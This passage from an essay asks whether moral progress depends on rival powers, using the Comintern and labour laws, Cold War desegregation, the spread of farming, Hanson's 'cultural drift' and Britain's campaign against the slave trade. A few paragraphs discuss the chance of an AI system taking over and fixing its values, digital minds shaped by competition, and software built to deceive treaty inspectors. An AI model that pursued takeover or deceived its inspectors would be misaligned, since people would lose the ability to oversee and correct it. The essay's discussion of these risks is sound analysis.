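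| Duration of sickness benefit in 1925 | 16 to 28 weeks longer |
| Duration of unemployment benefit in 1925 | 6 to 8 weeks longer |

The cut of about eleven hours a week is in the hours set by law, not the hours people actually worked. Rasmussen and Knutsen explain in *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* that they assigned a 72-hour week to every country without a law. A first law that set 48 hours therefore appears as a cut of 24 hours, even where most men had been working 54. Britain and the United States had no general national law because unions and employers mostly settled hours between themselves, so the data make their workers look worse off than they were. The pattern holds under other assumptions about unregulated countries, but the eleven-hour figure should not be taken literally.

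The timing is more persuasive. In 1916 the average legal week was about three hours shorter in the countries that later received invitations. The gap grew to six hours in 1917 and twelve in 1919. When Rasmussen and Knutsen tested the same countries as if the invitations had gone out in earlier years, the effect disappeared, so these countries were not simply continuing an older trend. But a great deal else happened around 1919 that might also explain the change.

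The war had just ended, and governments may have felt indebted to the people who had fought. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, made the 48-hour week one of its main aims. Prices had risen steeply, and socialists were entering governments. Revolutions had brought them to office in Germany and Austria by the end of 1918, so the eight-hour laws there were partly the work of people who wanted them. The estimate stays between about nine and thirteen hours when Rasmussen and Knutsen allow for each of these factors separately. *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, their short summary of the book, lists wartime mobilisation and the new labour organisation as possible causes besides fear. The labour organisation was itself arguably in part a response to Bolshevism, so the two are hard to separate.

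Geography is a bigger problem. Trotsky's list covered nearly every country in Europe, but the version printed in the appendices includes only the United States, Australia and Japan from elsewhere. (The book also treats Brazil and Turkey as invited.) So the comparison is largely between Europe and the rest of the world just after a war fought mainly in Europe. Outside Europe, the estimated effect falls to under six hours and is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries. The results are similar within Europe, but few European countries were left off the list to serve as a comparison.

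Trotsky may also have picked countries where workers were about to win reforms anyway. Rasmussen and Knutsen try to address this by predicting the invitations from whether a country's socialists had signed the Zimmerwald manifesto against the war in 1915, two years before the Bolsheviks took power. The estimated cut then grows to about 21 hours. This method works only if radicalism in 1915 affected later working hours through the invitations alone. That is doubtful, since a radical labour movement could also win shorter hours through strikes and elections.

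In 1989, invited countries still had a legal week three to five hours shorter than other countries, which Rasmussen and Knutsen treat as a legacy of the revolutionary threat. But the gap was already three hours in 1916, so the revolution may have caused little of the later difference. They argue that its effect lasted because the Comintern helped to found Communist parties, which kept up the pressure. In one sample that runs to 1988, invited countries have a week about 4.6 hours shorter. The difference drops to 2.6 hours, and is no longer statistically significant, when the analysis takes account of whether a country had a Communist party.

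Fear did not always lead to concessions. For the United States between 1917 and 1925, the appendices' summary of reforms lists a 1918 act against anarchist immigrants and a 1921 limit on immigration from Europe, but no national hours law or new benefits. Hungary, which had a Communist government for a few months in 1919, saw little reform afterwards. Rasmussen and Knutsen say they cannot yet explain why some elites relied on concessions and others on force. They suspected that more autocratic governments would choose force, but early tests did not clearly support that idea. The missing explanation is a serious gap for premise 2, because the same threat can produce shorter hours in one country and mass arrests in another.

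The Soviet government of 1919 was fighting a civil war and could barely feed its cities. A much weaker rival can have this effect, so fear of revolution could survive under mere unipolarity. But that fear, like the restraint Hume saw on the emperors of China, depends on rulers needing their people. Norwegian workers could stop production, and the army could not trust all its soldiers. A hegemon whose factories ran without workers would have much less to fear from a foreign example.

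### The Cold War case for desegregation

In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race. The timing is surprising, because congressional committees were hunting for communists, the government was dismissing employees it thought disloyal, and the Court had recently upheld several loyalty oaths. In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, Dudziak (1988) argues that official support for civil rights and official anticommunism served the same foreign policy, a connection she says historians had missed.

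Her main evidence is a brief that the Justice Department filed in December 1952, in the last weeks of Harry Truman's presidency. The federal government was not a party to the case, but it asked the justices to see racial discrimination in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny". It said the United States was trying to prove to people of every race that a free democracy was the best form of government. The brief also quoted the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who called discrimination a constant embarrassment in the daily conduct of foreign relations.

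Diplomats had been sending home evidence for this view for years. Foreign newspapers reported on lynchings and the treatment of visiting officials who were not white. In 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused to let Haiti's agriculture minister stay with the other guests at a conference he had been invited to. The same year, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) petitioned the United Nations about American racism, and the Soviet delegation supported the petition. In 1949 the American embassy in Moscow reported that race was one of the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. When the Court ruled, the government's Voice of America radio service broadcast the news in more than thirty languages, and newspapers called the decision a "blow to communism".

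These reports are good evidence about the State Department and the president's lawyers, but much weaker evidence about the nine justices who decided the case. Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion emphasizes the importance of education and the harm that segregation does to children. It doesn't mention foreign relations, and there is no direct evidence that the justices discussed them. Dudziak quotes two scholars who wrote in 1957 that it was inconceivable that the Cold War had no effect on the Court. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since the justices read newspapers and travelled. William O. Douglas, for example, was asked about lynching at his first press conference in India in 1950.

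The brief may also have helped for another reason. Philip Elman, the government lawyer mainly responsible for it, later said its great contribution was the idea that the Court could condemn segregation at once and let the states end it gradually. Justices who feared open defiance in the South could have found that idea more useful than the brief's points about the Soviet Union.

Dudziak argues that Cold War foreign policy was one critical factor among several. She grants that Truman and some of his officials cared about racial justice and wanted Black votes, and that Black Americans were pressing them hard. The evidence supports her claim as far as the executive branch is concerned.

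The Soviet rivalry made Norwegian politicians fear their own workers, whereas it made American diplomats worry about governments and peoples abroad who could choose between two sides. Competition for legitimacy depends on that choice. With only one great power, Indians and Haitians would have found segregation just as offensive, but Washington would have had less to lose by offending them.

### Interests, and who had them

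Dudziak presents her research as support for a theory that the legal scholar Derrick Bell published in 1980. Bell held that Black Americans make progress towards equality only when their interests converge with those of white people. In his account, white leaders could accept *Brown* because it helped the United States in its contest with communism, reassured Black veterans who might otherwise turn to radical politics, and removed an obstacle to industry in the South. He thought the decision would not have happened without this convergence.

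If white interests made reform possible, as Bell's theory holds, reform should stall when those interests change. Bell used this idea to explain why courts became less willing to enforce desegregation in the 1970s. On his view, losing an ideological rival would remove one of the few reasons powerful people have to correct an injustice. This is close to what defenders of premise 4 fear.

The theory is very hard to refute. Almost any reform benefits some white people in some way, so a determined reader can always find a convergence after the event. The theory also treats white Americans as having one set of interests, when white diplomats and white Southern politicians plainly wanted different things. Justin Driver, a law professor at Yale, made objections of this kind in 2011.

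*Brown and Red*, which Driver later wrote with Briker, helped to show how different those wants were. It challenges the now standard story that the Cold War favoured civil rights. It finds that many Americans, in the North as well as the South, thought the fight against communism required keeping segregation. These people saw integration as the work of an overbearing central government, much like the one in Moscow. They said racial equality would cause the kind of discord the Soviets wanted, and accused civil rights activists of communist ties.

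Briker and Driver think that much of this was sincere rather than a ploy, since segregationists had held such views long before 1954 and kept them long afterwards. The views also helped segregationists turn a regional custom into a national cause. And by blaming the lawsuits on communist agitators, they could keep claiming that Black Southerners were content with segregation.

Anticommunism also restricted the civil rights movement directly. In 1950 the State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport, in part because he criticised American racism abroad. The NAACP voted the same year to expel communists from its branches. The United States responded to worries about its image both by improving its conduct and by silencing people who criticised it.

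This weakens any simple inference from rivalry to moral improvement, but it doesn't refute Dudziak, since a rivalry can give arguments to reformers and their opponents at once. The contest with Moscow made race a matter of national security, and Americans then disagreed about which policy would make the nation secure. To explain why the reformers won in 1954, we have to look at other factors, such as who sat on the Court and how well the NAACP's lawyers had prepared.

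### What the movements could have won alone

The eight-hour day was already spreading before the Comintern existed. Uruguay enacted it in 1915, and in 1916 the United States Congress granted it to railway workers who were threatening to strike. Support in the Norwegian parliament rose from 22 percent of members in 1915 to 33 percent in 1918, though the second vote came after the Bolshevik Revolution. Later figures suggest that many countries would have shortened hours eventually. Countries without an invitation to the Comintern did so over the following decades, and the gap between them and the invited countries shrank from twelve hours in 1923 to between three and five by 1989. On this evidence, the Soviet threat mainly brought the change forward, which still mattered a great deal to people who would otherwise have spent their working lives under the old rules.

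It is harder to say what would have happened with desegregation without a rival. The civil rights movement had made progress before the Cold War. In 1938 the Supreme Court held that Missouri had to offer a Black applicant a legal education within the state if it offered one to white students. In 1941 the labour leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to march on Washington, and President Roosevelt responded by banning discrimination in the defence industries. Dudziak reports that the number of Black federal employees rose from 40,000 before the war to 300,000 in 1944. In a national survey that year, 68 percent of college students agreed that the country should end discrimination against Black Americans in schools and universities after the war.

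Most of these gains, however, came while the United States was preparing for or fighting a war against other ideological rivals. Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish social scientist whose *An American Dilemma* appeared in 1944, noted that German radio used America's treatment of Black people in broadcasts to Europe. The novelist Pearl Buck warned that Japan was doing the same in Asia. We therefore can't tell from the years before the Cold War what Americans would have done without a rival. The Missouri case is one of the few steps that clearly came before the war.

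Domestic protest was necessary. The Soviet Union could publicise segregation, but it did not bring the lawsuits or organise the boycotts, and foreign embarrassment had little effect where nobody at home forced the issue. In Norway, too, Moscow's help would have achieved little without large unions. The Soviet Union seems to have strengthened a domestic movement in both countries, though the evidence doesn't show by how much.

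### Reform for the sake of image

American diplomats could celebrate *Brown* on the day of the decision, but ten years later only about one in a hundred Black children in the states of the old Confederacy went to school with white children. Large-scale desegregation came after Congress voted in 1964 to let the government withhold money from segregated schools, and after the courts began to demand results.

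The government acted fastest when foreigners were watching. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used troops to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and pictures of the crowds outside went around the world. President Eisenhower sent in the army and told the nation on television that its enemies were gloating. He sent no soldiers to the hundreds of other Southern districts that stayed segregated without a confrontation. People abroad can notice a riot or a Supreme Court ruling much more easily than a school board that quietly does nothing.

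Such reforms count as moral change if they last, even if the motives behind them weren't pure. Norway's eight-hour law counts, although employers accepted it out of fear, but the pensions that parliament never introduced do not. School desegregation was mostly a change in legal doctrine in 1954, and it changed what Southern society permitted only when officials enforced it.

Beliefs may change after laws do, and partly because of them. In 1942, about a third of white Americans told pollsters that Black and white children should attend the same schools. That share rose to about half in 1956 and more than nine in ten by the mid-1990s. Norwegian employers had said that shorter hours would ruin industry, but industry survived, much as the Dutch Republic survived religious toleration in Hume's example. Even when rulers adopt a reform for bad reasons, living with it can let people see that their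 objections were wrong.

Buchanan and Powell's strict view ties moral progress to people's moral capacities, so a concession made out of fear does not yet count. This matters for premise 4 because people who changed only their conduct may revert when the pressure stops. In Norway, the reforms already in force still had voters and unions to defend them after the fear had gone, but the unfinished ones did not. A society that lost its rivals might therefore keep most of the reforms it made under pressure from them, but people whose grievances were noticed later would have to win their case without that pressure.

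## The spread of farming and the values that competition selects

Norwegian employers and American officials gave way under a rival's pressure, but they chose what to concede. Competition can also change how people live without anyone choosing it. Qin's conquests changed one region this way, and the spread of farming changed most of the world. If rivalry usually works like this, premise 2 is doubtful, because a way of life can make its followers numerous and strong while making their lives worse.

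In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi uses farming to explain what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A future fits the definition if competition makes it differ greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, and neither does competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election. The definition is morally neutral, so an evolutionary future could turn out well.

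### How farming spread

Farmland feeds more people than the same area of wild land, so farming communities grew. When they fought foragers for territory, they usually won because they had more people. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi thinks most people would have rejected this outcome, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide decision about it.

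Ancient DNA supports this account for Europe, where most of the first farmers descended mainly from people who had migrated from what is now Turkey. But in the Near East, several distinct groups of foragers took up farming where they already lived, in small steps over many generations, and people chose each step. People could also reverse such steps. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that the inhabitants of Britain largely gave up growing cereals some centuries after starting, and relied on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts until the Bronze Age. Many people therefore chose some part of the change, but nobody chose the worldwide shift to farming.

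### How early farmers lived

Assadi bases his claim that early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers on reviews of skeletal evidence by Clark Spencer Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009). He also quotes Jared Diamond, who called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but replies that it wasn't a mistake, since nobody made the decision.

Newer research mostly supports him. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) used the bones and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans to compare each person's height with the height predicted from their genes. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the first farming period were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, a sign of poor food or illness in childhood. But the difference fell to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for ancestry.

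Studies of the Agta, a people in the Philippines, some of whom are taking up farming, help explain how a less healthy way of life could spread. Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019) found that Agta who mainly farmed worked about ten hours a week more than those who mainly foraged. Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) found that settled Agta had more disease and more child deaths, but settled women had so many more births that they still raised larger families. Farming could spread in this way even if every farmer was worse off.

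The claim that early farmers lived worse is well supported for much of Europe and several other regions, but it doesn't hold everywhere. At Ban Chiang in Thailand, Michael Pietrusewsky and Michele Toomay Douglas found no clear decline in health as rice farming intensified. Skeletal evidence is also hard to interpret. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that chronic illness marks the bones only of people who live with it for some time, so damaged skeletons may belong to the hardier members of a population.

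Premise 2 is about moral change, not health. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that each way of obtaining energy favoured the values that suited it. Foragers who moved about and owned little tended to resent anyone who claimed to be their superior. Large farming societies needed people to accept lords, forced labour and the authority of husbands, and the societies whose members did so fared better in competition. Morris doesn't romanticise foragers, many of whom were violent. His generalisations are very broad, but if they are even roughly right, competition spread the acceptance of slavery and serfdom along with farming. In a reply in the same book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard insists on separating the values that people hold from the values that deserve to be held.

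### Three ways to stop the pressure

Assadi first asks whether there will be a world government, then, if not, whether there will be strong coordination among many actors, and, if there is neither, whether defence will have a strong advantage over attack. If the answer to all three is no, he finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future.

A world government could forbid a practice everywhere, even one that would help whoever adopted it. This makes a chosen future possible but doesn't ensure it, because the government might choose badly or break up. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time left before the earth can no longer support life.

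People can also limit competition by agreement, without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place, moved to the next place each day, and policed the system themselves. States likewise agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Agreements about power are harder. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide it sixty to forty and avoid the losses of fighting. But the second country has to worry that the first will use its new land to help take the rest. Countries also hide their strength, partly because revealing it can help an enemy. Assadi mentions robots that rivals might build together to enforce a treaty, but cites a 2015 programming contest as a reason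 to doubt them. Entrants were asked to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

Assadi's example of defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers replaced foragers on the good land of the major continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the most isolated islands. The sea let the Andamanese keep a way of life that would probably have lost to farming on the mainland. He considers whether distances in space could one day protect civilisations in the same way, and leaves the question open.

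The three questions also give a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. It is the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that coordination then fails, times the chance that defence has no strong advantage either. Assadi supplies no numbers, but someone who puts each chance at one half has to accept at least 12.5 percent. To get below 1 percent, a person would need to be about 80 percent confident in each of the three ways to escape. The calculation leaves out human extinction and assumes there is no fourth way.

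Only a world government requires a single power. Coordination and strong defences can both leave many political orders in place, so a person can accept everything Assadi writes about farming and still oppose a singleton. Assadi is also wary of world government. He quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without danger, because it would have no rivals to fall behind, and that stagnation might even make it more stable.

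### Hanson's case for selection between cultures

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries that cultures now face too little selection. He explains this view in an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He uses "cultural evolution" to mean natural selection acting on behaviour that people copy from one another, and he credits it with most of humanity's success.

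Hanson's argument depends on a distinction between variation within a culture and variation between cultures. A worker can try a new way of doing a task, and colleagues will copy it if it works. But if the company has one rule for how everyone documents their work, no worker can test a different rule. A bad rule is replaced only when companies that have it lose business to companies with better ones. Hanson thinks moral norms and laws are like the company rule. Nearly every country forbids people to sell their organs, for example, so almost nobody can find out what would happen if it were legal. A few large cultures are good at producing new technology because individuals can vary it, but it takes many separate cultures to test norms that everyone in a culture has to share.

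As evidence that selection between groups matters more, Hanson says most living species come from small, fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers, and that industries with many small firms innovate more. When the interviewer asked how large the biological effect was, he called it substantial but gave no figure. The analogy is also imperfect, because a species usually can't breed with its neighbours, whereas a society can copy a foreign law without dying out.

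Hanson compares a culture to a car that has to stay on a winding road. Staying on it depends on four conditions, and he thinks all four have worsened since 1700.

| Condition | Farming villages in 1700 | The world today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures and one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease destroyed cultures with harmful habits | Cultures rarely die, and differences in birth rates act slowly |
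| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubled in about a thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty years |
| Change within cultures | Slow, because people tried to live as their parents had | Fast, because people admire activists who change norms |

The result is what he calls cultural drift, in which norms change quickly but without regard to what would help a society survive. He treats falling birth rates as its clearest symptom. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop, and then insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to replace the present civilisation. He says the Amish, who number about 400,000 and double every twenty years, would dominate after another couple of centuries. But ten doublings over two centuries would bring them only to about 410 million, so the rest of the population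 would have to shrink enormously for them to dominate by then. Amish children would also have to stay Amish, generation after generation, in a changing world.

In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer considers Hanson's forecast about innovation the weakest part of his argument. Hanson bases the forecast partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd, a leading scholar of cultural evolution, thinks innovation depends much less on population in modern research institutions than it did in villages. Hanson replies that Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics.

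Even if the forecast is wrong, the idea of drift changes what a defender of premise 4 has to show. Somin and Mill feared that a society without rivals would stagnate. In Hanson's monoculture, norms change faster than ever because young people and activists keep changing them, but little removes the bad changes. A world under one power might therefore have plenty of moral change but have lost the means of correcting it. Hanson also suspects that liberal values spread over the past few centuries because the most successful societies were liberal and others feared falling behind. If so, premise 1 is right that emulation caused moral change, but the gains may not last once liberal societies stop being the most successful.

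### Lock-in and a government that works

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two ways values could stop changing. A ruler with unchanging values might take over the world and suppress any departure from them, or competition might continue in a stable environment until the fittest values prevailed everywhere.

Hanson thinks an AI takeover would require much more than immortal machines. Companies, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values shift, and software that nobody deletes still decays as people alter it. He accepts that one AI system improving itself very quickly could take over, but considers this unlikely. His argument counts against one route to lock-in, but it doesn't show that a ruler who had already won would be unable to keep power.

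Hanson's second complaint is about MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill doesn't want military strength or population growth to decide which values survive, so he suggests international limits on any one country's population and a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. Hanson answers that an authority strong enough to enforce this could itself fix everyone's values, probably sooner than competition would. He accuses MacAskill of not even considering this risk. That is a little unfair, since Hanson himself quotes MacAskill admitting that preventing a thorough lock-in would require locking in some institutions. But admitting this doesn't remove the danger, which Assadi also raises in his warning about world government.

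Kant expected a world monarchy to collapse because distant places are hard to govern. Hanson has likewise found some reassurance in the incompetence of governments, and doubts that a world government of any existing kind would last long. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a competent one run by futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets decide which policies would achieve them. If its goal was to survive as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, and its culture could meanwhile drift towards extinction.

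Futarchy is still Hanson's preferred cure for drift, provided that people give it a goal that a declining civilisation couldn't reach, such as having a million people live in space soon. Its success then depends heavily on choosing the right goal at the start. This is an odd position for someone who distrusts central control of values, and he concedes that handing such decisions to futarchy should feel frightening.

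### What AI would change

Hanson has lately become somewhat more hopeful, because AI might bring strong selection back. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* considers AI systems and emulations of human brains that get their values from a culture, as people do. If the law let owners copy these minds freely, their population would grow faster than the economy, and their wages would fall to the minimum they needed to keep running. Cultures that failed would then disappear quickly, as poor farming villages once did. Hanson is less sure that variety would increase, since cheap communication would keep pulling these minds towards a single culture. Their surroundings would also change even faster than ours.

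In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he concludes that most people refuse to let markets run more of human life but may be willing to let them run the lives of AI systems. He thinks people might prevent this if they love AI enough to protect it from market competition, or fear it enough to force it to share human values. In his view, forcing human values on AI stops AI cultures from evolving, though others regard it as basic safety.

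Hanson's hope closely resembles one of Assadi's examples of an evolutionary future. Assadi imagines digital minds that people can copy and alter. Competition shapes these minds for work until they have goals that almost nobody today would have chosen. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, they lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete. Hanson would still regret some losses, but he cares a great deal that something of ours continues. A commenter on his post asked why anyone would want such cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans altogether.

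### Adaptive and good

Assadi and Hanson can both be right. A trait is adaptive if it helps the people or groups that have it to last and multiply. Assadi denies only that being adaptive is the same as being good, or close enough to it that we can trust the winners. He grants that the two may be correlated, and points out that the present world contains many good things even though evolution produced much of it. Hanson argues that a culture that stops being adaptive will eventually vanish, along with everything its members cared about. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he too keeps the two ideas apart, listing preference and adaptiveness as separate standards for judging a government.

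They also agree that selection is unusually weak today. Assadi thinks this is why modern people can keep practices that don't help them compete, and he doubts that selection will stay weak. Hanson thinks the same freedom is letting people drift towards ruin.

Hanson's argument therefore supports rivalry only for someone who adds a further belief, the simplest being that survival matters, either for itself or because nothing else we value can continue without it. But this belief justifies only enough selection to prevent collapse, and doesn't guarantee that the survivors will be decent. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why someone who fears that illiberal groups will outnumber liberal ones needs a theory of cultural evolution at all. The theory offers an explanation of why birth rates fell, but it can't show that the liberal culture deserves to survive, and strong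 selection might not have favoured that culture anyway. Hanson most values open inquiry, and admits he isn't sure that markets would preserve it.

The other possible belief is that better societies tend to be stronger. Kant thought so, arguing that a government afraid of war has to leave its people some freedom. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam offer modern evidence in *Democracies at War* (2002), reporting that democracies win about three-quarters of the wars they fight, partly because their leaders avoid wars they expect to lose. Alexander Downes questioned the finding in 2009, after changing how draws and countries that joined a war late were coded in the data. Any link between a society's goodness and its strength would also weaken if rulers no longer needed willing soldiers and workers, as would the restraint Hume saw on China's emperors.

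History gives little support for a general link between selection and moral progress. The world of 1700, in which Hanson thinks cultural evolution worked well, had slavery or serfdom on several continents. Thousands of years of war, famine and strong selection had not removed them. Most of the campaigns that ended them came in the next two centuries, when by his account selection was weakening and activists were changing norms on purpose. Hanson could answer that two centuries is too short to know whether these changes will last. But people can judge abolition to be moral progress without knowing whether abolitionist societies will have more children.

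### When copying is a choice

Assadi's objection applies most directly to conquest. The Second World War ended Nazi rule, but it also put much of Eastern Europe under Stalin, and military strength decided both outcomes.

Emulation often works in the same way, though it kills fewer people. Meiji Japan copied conscription as well as law codes, and a frightened ruler could just as easily copy a secret police. Emulation escapes the objection only if those copying a foreign practice can refuse it without being destroyed, judge it by how people live under it, and give a say to everyone who will have to live with the result. Hume's example of Dutch toleration comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. No country had to tolerate dissenters to survive, and visitors could see that the Dutch lived in good order, although Dutch wealth and sea power surely made the example more attractive.

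Persuasion arguably tracks what is good better than selection does, since it can change people's minds without anyone losing a war or dying out. *Cultural Evolution*, a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats the spread of traits between societies as a separate force from selection by fitness. In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says the most important ways to improve moral views are reason, reflection and empathy, and persuasion based on them. Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much so far. The Norwegian employers, who gave way without changing their minds, are an example that supports his view. The most persuasive ideas also may not be the best, because people repeat what flatters or frightens them. Persuasion is more trustworthy where people can check what they hear, listen to opponents and reject an idea without being punished.

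People can choose this way more easily when their country is safe from attack, and rival countries can be safe if defence is strong or if they keep their agreements. But a government that is safe from its neighbours can also refuse to learn from them, so its worst values may last as long as its borders are secure.

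## Periods when one power dominated: Britain at sea and America after 1991

Few governments have had less to fear from their neighbours than Britain's after 1815 or America's after 1991. The Royal Navy had defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, and for most of the nineteenth century no other navy could match it. The United States lost its only military equal when the Soviet Union broke up. If moral change needs an equal rival, it should have slowed in both periods. Yet Britain spent sixty years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, and dozens of countries became more democratic in the 1990s. These cases are the best historical evidence against premise 4, provided the changes came from within the dominant order, not from rivalries that had just ended or were still going on.

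### How a quarrel with America made slavery a British question

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. People who learned about the slave trade were often horrified but did nothing. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown tried to explain the delay. He says in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an Asterisk interview about the book, that one of its main contributions is to explore the gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it.

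Brown argues that the dispute over American independence helped close the gap. Colonists accused Parliament of trying to enslave them. Samuel Johnson replied in 1775 by asking why the loudest "yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers, and Americans such as Benjamin Franklin answered that British merchants had supplied the slaves. Brown compares these exchanges to children blaming each other in a schoolyard, though he also thinks they show guilty consciences. Few of the accusers wanted to free anybody, but they had turned slavery into a test of whether a political opponent deserved respect.

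Defeat in the war damaged Britain's reputation as the home of liberty, and opposing the slave trade was a way to repair it. Brown uses "moral capital" to mean the standing that people gain from supporting a good cause and can then use for other purposes. Evangelical Anglicans, for example, hoped that opposing the slave trade would win respect for their wider campaign to reform British religion and manners. American independence also took many slaveholders out of the empire, so Caribbean sugar planters had fewer allies when the campaign against the slave trade began.

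Rivalry worked here through competition for legitimacy, although the rivals were two halves of an empire that was splitting. Rivalry with France at first set abolition back. The House of Commons passed bills against the slave trade in 1792 and 1793, but the Lords shelved them. French republicans then executed their king and abolished slavery, and British conservatives came to see abolition as a revolutionary cause. The campaign took more than ten years to recover. After Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, abolitionists could present abolition as proof that Britain was morally superior to France. During the Cold War, supporters and opponents of segregation similarly both used the contest with Moscow to argue their case.

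### Treaties, patrols and coercion

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. British ships had carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Denmark had decided in 1792 to end its own small slave trade, partly because its officials thought Britain and France would soon abolish theirs and then press other countries to do the same.

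Most governments agreed in principle to end the slave trade. France promised to do so in 1815, Spain and Portugal in 1817, and Brazil in 1826. But under the law of the sea, a British warship could not stop a foreign merchant ship in peacetime without permission from that ship's country. Britain therefore sought treaties that let warships of either country search ships flying the other's flag, and that set up courts with judges from both countries to decide what happened to captured ships. The treaties would also let the courts condemn a ship fitted out for slaving, with shackles and extra water casks for example, even if it had no captives on board. A single country that refused could defeat the system, because slavers changed flags, often to the American one.

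Britain's anti-slavery patrols off West Africa grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. At its peak, anti-slavery work occupied more than 14 percent of the navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slavers still carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Britain made its task harder in 1846, when it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than colonial sugar. Demand for slaves then rose in Brazil and Cuba.

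Britain did more to suppress the slave trade by coercing governments than by chasing ships. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and within three years Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament authorised similar searches of Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and fought a brief undeclared war. Brazil banned the trade that September and enforced the ban. Some Brazilian leaders also supported the ban because they feared slave revolts, but earlier promises made without British force had achieved little.

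Britain could not treat stronger countries this way. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. French anger over searches forced Britain to suspend its agreement with France in 1845. Both countries suspected that the campaign against the slave trade was a cover for controlling the seas. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war. The last large branch of the trade ended when Cuba banned imports in 1867.

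Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade, and French and American decisions with ending the rest. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes the treaties as one of the first international systems to enforce a humanitarian rule by military means. By the 1840s diplomats were calling slavery a crime against humanity. Britain's dominance helped turn one country's reform into an international norm, but this took sixty years even though its navy had no equal.

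### What the campaign cost and why Parliament paid

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. About 5,000 British people died, mostly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa. They put the economic cost at 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, compared with the 0.23 percent of national product that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. (The separate items in their table add up to 1.95 percent, a little more than the total they print.)

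More than half of that figure comes from two estimates of business that Britain lost, in the slave trade itself and in exports to its own sugar colonies. These estimates assume that British merchants would otherwise have kept a large share of a growing slave economy. They are good evidence against the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain abolished the trade for profit. But they don't show that policing the seas was expensive for a dominant navy, since diplomacy, courts and naval patrols cost only 0.05 percent of national income a year.

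Britain's safety probably made the losses easier to accept. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850, and a country that expected to fight for survival might have refused to give up so much trade to competitors. Kaufmann and Pape note that Trafalgar had made the empire more secure shortly before Parliament acted. At least for reforms that cost money and help foreigners, this counts against Kant's view that fear of an enemy makes governments behave better.

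Kaufmann and Pape trace the motive to religion and party politics. Most of the campaign's support came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. They saw the slave owners, the aristocracy and the official church as parts of one corrupt system that also oppressed them at home. They also believed God punished whole nations for their sins, and many people had taken the loss of the American colonies as a warning. Concern for Africans mattered, but Kaufmann and Pape think concern for foreigners would not have been enough to make people accept such sacrifices.

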